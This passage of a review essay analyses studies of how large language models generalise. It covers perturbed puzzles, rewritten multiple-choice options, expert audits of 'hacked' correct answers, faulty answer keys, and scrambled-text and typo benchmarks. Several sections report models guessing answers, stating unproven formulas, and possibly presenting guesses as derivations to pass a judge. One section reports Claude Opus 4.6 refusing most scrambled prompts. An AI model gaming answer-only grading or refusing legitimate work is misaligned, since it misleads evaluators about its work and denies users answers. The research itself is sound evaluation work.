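Versions of a puzzle about a family differ much less in difficulty. Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is $M+1$, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked many models this question with four different pairs of numbers, none above 7. They asked each version at least 30 times.

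Among the models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o did best, with 59% right on average, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 51% and GPT-4 with 48%. Most others stayed below 40%, and several never got it right. GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never, although only the numbers had changed. With 60 attempts per version, chance can't explain the difference.

To find the cause, the researchers kept the description of the family and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The answer to the last question is also $M+1$. Models that had failed the original puzzle did well on all three, so they could handle the small numbers, the family relations and the fact that Alice is a girl. In the original puzzle, they often failed to count Alice among her brother's sisters.

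GPT-4 was right with some numbers and wrong with others. A shortcut of always repeating the number of sisters in the question can't explain this, because it would fail every version equally. The experiment shows that something irrelevant affected the answer, but doesn't identify what it was.

Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that later models learned the puzzle itself. They published the puzzle in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved it almost every time. But the model did much worse on an unpublished version that mentions both Alice and a brother called Bob. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern after the researchers fine-tuned it on the original puzzle, much as BERT had mastered HANS's templates while still relying partly on word overlap. This makes contamination plausible for Claude, although there was little time for the puzzle to get into its training data.

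Reasoning models did better, but not all of them solved the puzzles. To reduce the risk of contamination, the researchers tested them on a version about male and female friends instead of siblings. The table compares their accuracy on this version and on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
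| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 94.5 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 7B | 92.8 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3 | 0.3 |

The open-weight reasoning models still did much better with some numbers than with others. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on this puzzle and two longer ones, and their scores fluctuated only weakly. (The paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models that fluctuate strongly, but the detailed results contradict this.) Since o3-mini dates from early 2025, these results are weak evidence about current closed models.

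The 0.3% in the last row is hard to explain by carelessness. A model that solves 94% of competition problems and almost none of these probably reads the puzzle consistently, but not as intended. Nezhurina and colleagues say that adults can easily solve the original, but the main experiments include no human participants, so they don't test whether the friends version is as clear as it is meant to be. They also acknowledge that their puzzles are not very diverse. Failure on them shows that a model's competence has a gap, but not how many other simple problems it would fail.

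### Longer options and missing answers

Researchers can rewrite the options in a multiple-choice test and leave the questions unchanged. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to lengthen options without adding anything that helps answer the question. For example, a question about the capital of France might list "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine" next to three plain city names. Another version lengthens a wrong option, such as Berlin, and leaves Paris plain. The table shows the models' accuracy on the MMLU exam questions when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

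| Model | Original options | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.7 | 90.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | 93.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |

These results are stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop alone would be, because the scores move in both directions, as they would if the models preferred long options. Greater difficulty could explain the lower scores in the last column but not the higher scores in the middle one. The preference was strong in the smallest model, whose scores on the two rewrites differ by 53 points, and weak in GPT-4o, whose scores differ by 6.

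Part of the rise could still come from hints in the lengthened options, because GPT-4o had the right answer when it wrote them and might have described right and wrong options differently. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found a problem in only one; obvious hints were therefore rare.

They also turned each question into two statements, one true and one false, and counted a model as right only if it judged both correctly. Guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, as it does with four options. GPT-4o's score on MMLU fell from 85% to 60%. But choosing the best of four options is easier than judging a statement on its own, because a model can compare the options and pick the most likely one without being sure it is right. The 25-point drop therefore reflects the harder task as well as any reliance on the multiple-choice format.

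Their third change replaced nouns in GSM8K problems, which lowered GPT-4o's score from 87% to 80%. This seems to conflict with the small effect of new names in GSM-Symbolic. However, GPT-4o mini, prompted to be imaginative, chose the replacements, so some of the new problems may have been stranger or less clear than the originals.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of the questions, about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The condition usually resolves by itself, so the correct answer was originally "Reassurance".

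All six models did worse, even though the prompt asked them to reason. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. The paper's figures for the other three are inconsistent. In its table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 26 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash 34 and GPT-4o 37, but in the text the losses are 34, 37 and 26 respectively. Dolan's article repeats the figures from the text. The confidence intervals also look wrong, since every limit is a multiple of 1/74 although the test had 68 questions. These errors don't change the overall result, because all three models lost at least 26 points in both versions.

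Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should keep its score. That holds for someone who works out the answer before looking for it among the options. But exam questions often ask for the most appropriate next step, and with the best option gone, a test-taker has to decide that the second-best one is not good enough. This is a harder judgement, and clinicians might do worse at it too, but the study did not measure how well they answered the two versions.

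Memorised answers are an unlikely cause of the drop. A model that had memorised "Reassurance" as the answer should be more likely to choose "None of the other answers" when "Reassurance" is missing. A tendency to avoid "None of the other answers", whatever the question, would fit the results better. Adding this option to questions that still include the right answer would test this, because a model with that tendency would lose no accuracy on them.

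## Expert audits of correct answers and of answer keys

When a model's score drops on rewritten questions, researchers have to infer the cause from the pattern of wrong answers. Reading the model's written solutions gives more direct evidence. It can also help them check whether the model reached its correct answers by guessing, trying numbers until one fitted, or recalling a formula it could not justify.

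The research group Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025. The problems came from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Thirteen final answers were right, but the model had reached a substantial minority of these by "cheesing", Epoch AI's term for guessing without the intended reasoning. In one case it made a correct conjecture and used it without trying to prove it. Mahdavi and colleagues found a larger problem in 2025, when they checked solutions to olympiad questions by hand. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), only 12.5% of o1's solutions with a right final answer were fully correct. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for three other models.

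Newer models are much better at writing full proofs than older ones. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), expert graders gave no model more than 30% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 olympiad. But most benchmarks require only a final answer, so a model can score well without a proof.

### What counts as a hacked solution

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call a right answer "hacked" if, at an essential step, the solution uses a shortcut instead of the ability the question is meant to test. They decide this by asking three questions:

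1. Does the shortcut replace the step that the question is meant to test? Guessing a minor intermediate value does not count.
2. Does it bypass the intended ability? A valid method that merely differs from the official solution does not count.
3. Does the reasoning fail to establish the answer? Showing that a guess fits some of the conditions is not enough if other answers might fit too.

Two chemistry solutions both reached their answers by trying candidates, but only the second showed that its answer was the right one. In the first, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, found that it fitted, and stopped without ruling out thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), whose figures it never calculated. In the second, a model derived an equation relating the masses of a salt's two parts. It then tried iron, checked every condition,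 and used the equation to exclude other metals.

One physics problem was to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope with zero natural length. The model got stuck analyzing the forces, recalled that the answer is a parabola, wrote "I've seen this" and added a two-line justification. A mathematics problem was to find the longest closed tour of 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model stated a formula as "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and then substituted 1,038.

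Three small cases do not prove such a formula. Joining two, three, four and five points on a circle with straight lines divides the circle into at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. With six points the maximum is 31, not the 32 that continued doubling would give.

Formula guessing accounted for 66% of the hacked physics solutions, and guessing the answer for 60% of those in chemistry. Searching for an answer or extending a pattern was mostly confined to mathematics, where candidates are often easy to check. Ren and colleagues suggest that training may encourage all these habits, because guessing and checking is always better than giving up for a model rewarded only for its final answer. They did not test this with a training experiment. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes similar solutions from a small model trained with such a reward. In one,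 the model wrote $x=1003$ without justification after several confused steps.

### Six primes found by search

Another example from Ren and colleagues fits the definition less well. The question asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality. It then multiplied runs of six primes until one gave the number. Ren and colleagues count this as hacked because the model replaced the intended derivation with a numerical search, which confirmed only that the candidate matched the product.

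But matching the product is enough to prove the answer. Every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so no other six primes could give the same product. The sixth root also narrows the search, because it must lie between the smallest and the largest of the six. The same method works for two consecutive primes whose product is 1,763. The square root is just under 42, the primes on either side are 41 and 43, and $41\times43=1763$. The paper's own rules allow testing candidates when it is an accepted method and the check is conclusive, as this one is. The paper does not describe the derivation it would have accepted.

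A solution can therefore be a complete proof without using the method the question's author intended. The search is enough for finding the six primes, but measuring a model's ability also requires knowing whether its method would work on the other problems the benchmark is supposed to represent. The search would work for other products of consecutive primes but not for six primes of very different sizes, so a question about such primes would be a conflicting example for it.

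Mathematicians generally accept a valid proof even if it is laborious. In June 2026, expert graders marked AI-written proofs for First Proof, a test built from research problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes one AI that used a strategy the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to carry out. If a benchmark is meant to test for a shorter argument, the question has to rule out the tedious one.

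Unlike with the six primes, the model never showed that its answer was right for the tour of 1,038 points. Counting both as hacked groups unsupported answers with well-supported ones that the author did not intend, and readers cannot tell from the score how many there are of each.

### Experts and an automatic judge

To apply the definition at scale, Ren and colleagues first collected expert labels for 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about a hundred each in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One expert with a PhD in the field labelled each solution and later reviewed their own label. Because no second expert labelled the solutions, the study doesn't measure how often specialists would disagree about what a question is meant to test.

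The experts called 35.2% of the solutions hacked. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an early version of their judge flagged as suspicious, so the percentage is not an estimate of how common hacking is.

The final judge is a vote among the same three models, each of which sees the question and the solution but not the official answer. If one of the three wrote the solution, it doesn't vote, and the other two must agree before the solution counts as hacked. This judge can be compared with human experts, unlike the automatic explanation scores in the Shortcut Suite. It agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, while a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed on about 65%.

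The judge found 63 of the 103 solutions that experts had called hacked (61.2%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 they had called clean (16.8%). It did worst in chemistry, where it found only 44% of the hacked solutions. Most of its remaining errors in chemistry and physics occurred because it did not redo the specialist's work, such as calculating the metal content of rival compounds. An early version of the judge, which used a single model, had also accepted a solution's claim that exhaustive checking showed a number was prime. An expert calculated that the number was $23^2\times1867$. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes similar leniency in models that grade university proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave 0.9 out of 1 to a proof that lacked a necessary assumption.

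Since the judge missed more hacked solutions than it falsely flagged, Ren and colleagues call all their hacking rates lower bounds. That does not follow for every model, because it depends on how many solutions are really hacked. If the true share is $h$ and the judge's error rates stay the same, the share it flags will be

$$0.612\,h+0.168\,(1-h).$$

The judge flags too few solutions when 40% are hacked (about 35%) and too many when 10% are hacked (about 21%). Its missed hacks and false alarms cancel out when about 30% of solutions are hacked.

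The error rates may differ on ordinary solutions, which are less suspicious on average than the labelled ones. Ren and colleagues also separately corrected for having used their early judge to pick the 300 solutions. This correction raised the estimated rate for the three labelled models in every subject, for example from 31% to about 37% in mathematics. The increase supports the claim of undercounting for those three models but not for the other eight in the study.

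### Accuracy with and without hacked answers

Ren and colleagues ran the judge on 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard questions from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. They then calculated derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA), which gives credit only for right answers that the judge did not flag. If $C_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is right and $H_i$ is 1 when the judge flags it, then for $n$ questions

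$$\text{DAA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}C_i\,(1-H_i).$$

DAA equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that the judge did not flag. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly, and the judge flagged 21.0% of those answers, so its DAA is $48.1\%\times(1-0.210)=38.0\%$. The table gives the figures for five of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers flagged as hacked | DAA |
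|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy and Kimi-K3 the highest DAA. Each model answered only a little over 300 questions, so Kimi-K3's lead over Gemini in DAA is about four questions. Gemini also had an advantage because only two models judged its solutions and both had to agree to flag one, while flagging an answer by Kimi-K3 or GPT-5.5 took two votes out of three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't respond to 22.7% of the questions and Kimi-K3 didn't respond to 7.2%, so the table alone is a poor basis for comparing open-weight with closed models.

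Across all eleven models, the judge flagged between 8.2% (Gemini) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of right answers. The researchers included GPT-4.1 as a weaker model for comparison, and it had only about 34 right answers, of which the judge flagged about 15. The steep rise in this share that Ren and colleagues report as models weaken depends mainly on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 was less than half as accurate as GPT-5.5 but had a slightly smaller share of its right answers flagged (19.0%).

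Newer versions of a model usually used fewer shortcuts. With one outside judge for each family, the share of flagged solutions fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

The judge also flagged a larger share of solutions to harder questions: 2.2% for textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for HLE. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, which the paper's definition of a hack excludes, so they don't show how often models reached right answers by shortcuts. The textbook figure also comes from a stronger group of models, but the rate still rose clearly with difficulty when the researchers kept only the strongest current version from each family: 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

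The judge flagged 42% of solutions to HLE's mathematics questions but only 16% of those to PHYBench, a benchmark of hard physics problems, so something besides difficulty affects the rate. Ren and colleagues suggest that the form of the answer may matter, since a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a long formula. Their marking may also have accepted some wrong answers, because it allowed any numerical answer within 5% of the official one. For example, 97 would pass when the correct answer was an exact count of 100.

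### An instruction against shortcuts

If models use shortcuts only because they are convenient, they should be able to derive the same answers when told to. Ren and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 336 questions each, with one of four instructions added to the prompt. The ban list named the forbidden shortcuts. Under the necessity instruction, the model had to prove that no other answer was possible. The guardrail instruction explained the grading rule but allowed systematic search when a question needed it. The strictest, pre-commitment, required the model to name its method before starting and mark each key step as derived or guessed. All four allowed the model to say it could not solve the problem rigorously. The table gives the averages for the three models in per cent.

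| Instruction | Accuracy | DAA | Solutions flagged | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 34.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Ban list | 38.3 | 34.8 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Necessity | 37.6 | 34.1 | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| Guardrail | 39.8 | 35.1 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Pre-commitment | 33.3 | 31.3 | 6.9 | 22.5 |

With pre-commitment, accuracy fell by 8.2 points and DAA by 3.4. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost score came from shortcuts and reflected little real ability. The figures support this only in part, since 3.4 of the 8.2 points came from answers that the judge would have accepted. Claude accounted for most of the drop in DAA. Its accuracy fell from 51.0% to 34.8% and its DAA from 41.2% to 33.0%, so about half of its lost score had counted as properly derived. Gemini's DAA barely changed, falling from 43.2% to 42.6%.

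The guardrail instruction worked better, cutting the share of flagged solutions almost by half while DAA rose slightly. On competition mathematics, the necessity instruction raised DAA from 51.9% to 56.2%, so models may have derived some of the answers they had previously guessed. On the hardest questions, the models mostly stopped answering.

The instructions and the judge's rules came from the same expert labels, so a model that reads the instructions learns what the judge checks for and could present a guess as a derivation. The option of giving no answer reduces the incentive to do this but does not rule it out. The judge can assess only the written solution, which may not reflect how the model found its answer.

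### Wrong answer keys and wrong marking

A benchmark can also mark a right answer wrong. While labelling solutions for the hacking study, the experts noticed that about 3% of the questions had a wrong official answer or could not be solved as written. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) systematically checked HLE, the source of many of those questions, and found far more faults. It confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left the remaining 689 unresolved. The faults include ambiguous wording and notation as well as wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

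*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) found an even larger effect. The study tested leading models on six physics benchmarks. Physicists then examined 250 questions, drawn from four of the benchmarks, on which GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed 143 of the failures to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to faulty marking, and only 12 to the model.

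One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls with a fourth on top. The model's answer was $P/(3\sqrt6)$ and the key's was $\sqrt6\,P/18$, where $P$ is the weight of a ball. The two are equal, but the marking program compared how the formulas were written and scored the model's answer zero. Another question, about the angles between four stars, asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form $1-\cos\theta$. The key's answer was $-\sqrt2$, which is impossible because neither quantity can be negative. The model's answer, $2-\sqrt2$, was right. A third question asks for an electron's time of flight without giving its speed or the distance.

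Ansari and colleagues then removed or repaired the faulty questions, improved the marking and retested the models. The table gives average accuracy over repeated attempts, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after | Gemini 3.1 Pro before | Gemini 3.1 Pro after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 / 87 | 26.5 | 90.2 | 46.5 | 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 / 74 | 13.0 | 94.6 | 11.3 | 87.8 |
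| UGPhysics | 100 / 82 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 86.5 | 90.9 |
| HLE, physics | 202 / 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 | 41.0 | 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 / 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 | 50.5 | 78.1 |
| CritPt | 70 / 54 | 32.3 | 87.5 | 17.7 | 54.6 |

The two scores in each pair come from different sets of questions, and this matters most for HLE. The physicists removed 86 of its 202 physics questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every one of them in the run they examined. If those questions had added nothing to its original score, removing them would alone have raised it from 47% to 82%. Removing questions with wrong keys is reasonable, but nobody checked the questions that the model had passed. Question writers may also make more mistakes on harder questions, which would make the remaining ones easier on average.

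The results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter, are stronger evidence. Specialists reviewed every question, whether or not the model had passed it, and repaired 29 and removed only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose 26 points after these changes, even though the same kind of judge marked the answers both times.

On CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, most of the increase came from changing the answer key. The official answers are not public, so specialists worked out their own for 56 of the 70 challenges. Marked against these answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% before any questions were corrected, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. The specialists could use AI tools if they verified the results themselves, so their answers may not be fully independent of typical model answers. In a separate review, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's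 problem statements, and its model Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

Two physicists reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on the labels for 56 of them (28.6%), which a third reviewer then settled. Most disagreements were about whether the question or the marking was at fault. In 22 cases they disagreed about whether the model was at fault, which is more than the 12 failures finally attributed to it. The exact number of model errors is therefore uncertain, but even adding all 22 to the 12 would give only 34 of the 250 failures.

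Some of the remaining errors are the reverse of a hacked solution, with mostly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. One question asks for the sum of three factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol did the physics correctly and found factors of 48, 16 and 128, but it got no credit because it added their reciprocals instead.

Mathematics benchmarks also have faulty keys. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Such errors can account for a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. If 5% of the keys are wrong, they cause at most a tenth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, but they can cause all the failures of one that scores 95%.

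Hacked solutions make a score too high and wrong keys usually make it too low, but the two errors don't simply cancel out. Suppose a model gets credit for 48 of 100 questions, 10 of them through shortcuts, and fails another 20 because their keys are wrong. Its accuracy is 48% and its DAA is 38%. Without the 20 faulty questions, these figures rise to 60% and 47.5%. The physics study corrected the keys but did not check how the models reached their right answers. The hacking study checked how they reached them but did not correct the keys.

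In physics, the faulty keys and marking probably matter more. On the physics questions in the test of instructions, the three models averaged 28.1% accuracy and 26.7% DAA without any added instruction, a difference of 1.4 points. The corrections raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on HLE's physics questions by 24 points, although part of that rise came from dropping questions.

Scores can also be too high on agent benchmarks, where a model uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*) examined 2,385 runs and found that access to answers had inflated scores on some of these benchmarks. Five of the sets of runs showed no such problem.

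## Open-weight and closed models compared

In the Shortcut Suite, the best closed models of 2023 scored higher than the open-weight ones on ordinary questions but still lost accuracy on altered ones. Two 2026 studies compared newer models and found different results. In one, altered text barely lowered the scores of two of the three closed models but badly lowered those of several open-weight models. In the other, scores fell by about the same amount for both kinds of model.

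### Competition problems in scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters the text of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, in 13 ways. Three change words, for example by inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives or replacing terms with their opposites. Three mix the problem with a second one, alternating lines, words or single characters. Alternating characters turns "prime" and "angle" into "parnigmlee". Three reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters within each word. Four lay the text out in a grid, for example in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle.

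Each change preserves the numbers, the logic and the answer, and a program can undo it exactly. For every change except "not not", the prompt includes an explanation of the change and an instruction to restore the problem before solving it.

GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average across the 13 changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the five open-weight models, which have 7 to 120 billion parameters, Qwen3-30B lost 47%, and the largest reported average loss was 54%. All the models did fairly well when only words changed. The open-weight models had the most trouble with changes that rearrange text or break words into letters. Language models read text in tokens, chunks that are often whole words, so scattering a word's letters produces very different tokens. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell to 0% on the zigzag and on problems mixed by character. On the 2024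 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when it ran up and down the columns, and Qwen3-30B's score dropped from 16% to about 1%.

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. But a model has to restore the text before it can do any mathematics, and the benchmark scores only the final answer, so a model that can't put the letters back in order will score 0% however well it reasons. The researchers consider restoring the text trivial for a person with pen and paper but report no human scores. The results are therefore better evidence of how models handle unusual text than of whether they solve AIME problems by shortcuts.

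The scoring also affects the comparison, because any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems and got none right, so many of its answers probably hit the limit. The limit can't explain Qwen3-30B's 1% on the columns, because its answers there averaged 13,000 tokens.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the worst open-weight models, but mostly because it refused to answer, rejecting the vast majority of prompts with rearranged characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassify such text as an attempt to manipulate the model, though they did not test this. Suppose a model solves 96% of the ordinary problems, refuses half of the scrambled ones and solves 96% of the rest. Its score drops to 48% even though it is just as accurate on the problems it attempts. These refusals are not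 evidence of a shortcut, although someone who needs an answer would rightly count them as failures.

A second experiment required no decoding. The researchers put several unaltered problems into one prompt, raised the limit to 128,000 tokens and scored only the last problem. All five open-weight models did worse on a problem when others came before it, while the closed models held up better. In three of the open-weight models, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier part of the text contributes to the next token. While these models worked on the fourth problem, their middle and later layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the first three. The paper attributes the decline to this, but it doesn't show that accuracy recovers when that attention is removed. It also can't show that the closed models distribute their attention differently, since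 outsiders can't measure it.

### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made much milder changes for *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, in 15 ways that fall into four groups:

- **Words:** typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and merged or split words.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
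- **Added text:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrase:** three kinds of rewording by GPT-4o.

GPT-5 reviewed 2,400 questions with the riskiest word changes to check that they still had the same answers, and found that only five had lost essential information. Three experts checked some of the questions and mostly agreed with GPT-5's judgments.

The table shows each model's accuracy on the original questions in per cent and its losses in percentage points. For each of the four groups, the paper reports the loss from the most harmful change, then averages these four losses. The last column is the plain average loss over all 15 changes, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

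| Model | Original | Words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase | Average of groups | Average of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |

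Romanou and colleagues conclude that closed models are about as sensitive as open-weight ones. By either average, Claude lost the least, but GPT-5 lost more than Qwen-32B. Reporting only the worst change in each group makes every model look more fragile than it usually is. For example, Claude's 1.9-point loss for padding came from quotation marks, while extra spaces and line breaks slightly raised its score.

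GPT-5 scored 7.5 points below Qwen-32B on the original questions, probably because it ran with minimal reasoning, and the researchers call its results a lower bound. Its score also fell by at least 3.5 points on each of the 12 changes other than padding. Even adding spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, though this barely affected Claude and Qwen-32B. Memory of the questions' exact wording could explain this pattern, since padding leaves the wording intact. But adding a persona also leaves it intact, and that lowered GPT-5's score by 4 points.

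### Item difficulty and prompt sensitivity

A model's average loss doesn't show how often individual answers change, because some questions may go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variance of a model's results into two parts. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of it. Then

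$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\bigr)}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\bigr]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}.$$

The first part is large if the model always gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large if its success on the same question depends on the version. Here is an invented example with four questions in four versions:

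| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Persona | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. Prompt sensitivity is the average of the last column, 0.125. Item difficulty is the variance of the four averages, also 0.125. Prompt sensitivity therefore makes up 50% of the total, and this share is the paper's brittleness score.

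The brittleness score is roughly 50% for most of the open-weight models and above 25% for the closed ones, but scores are hard to compare between models with different accuracies. Suppose a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right in half their versions. Its prompt sensitivity is $0.02\times0.25=0.005$ and its total variance is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$. The ratio of the two gives a brittleness score that is also about 50%, even though only two answers in a hundred change. The score also includes any randomness in the model's answers, because the researchers ran each version only once.

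Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change to the prompt, and the order differed in 63% of cases. Many of these differences were probably small. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94, and the correlation averaged 0.91 after spaces were added around punctuation in prompts without solved examples. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the order more, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.67. The ranking included no closed models, so it doesn't show whether a change of wording could put an open-weight model ahead of a closed one.

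### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies altered their questions in very different ways. A model can answer a question with typos or quotation marks without first decoding it, but it has to reassemble the hardest AIME versions letter by letter. The open-weight models' scores fell most on versions of this kind.

The studies also gave the closed models different amounts of reasoning. Golikov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude at their highest reasoning settings, which could let them restore a text step by step, while *Brittlebench* ran GPT-5 at its lowest. More reasoning may help less with milder changes. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason about questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces, its average loss fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

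Among open-weight models, score losses vary with model size. Llama 3.1 lost 11.5 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.7 at 70 billion. Qwen's losses were less regular, averaging 4.6 points at 4 billion parameters, 6.6 at 8 billion and 3.6 at 32 billion. A study that includes many small models will therefore tend to make open-weight models look fragile.

Finally, both studies count some failures that have little to do with solving the problem. In the AIME study, these are refusals and answers that reached the token limit. *Brittlebench* accepts only an answer inside a particular pair of tags. When the prompt included solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, below the roughly 20% to 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of its answers weren't in the required format. Part of the model's large loss from padding may therefore come from the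 scoring, as Hua and colleagues argued about prompt sensitivity in general.

### Typos with and without reasoning

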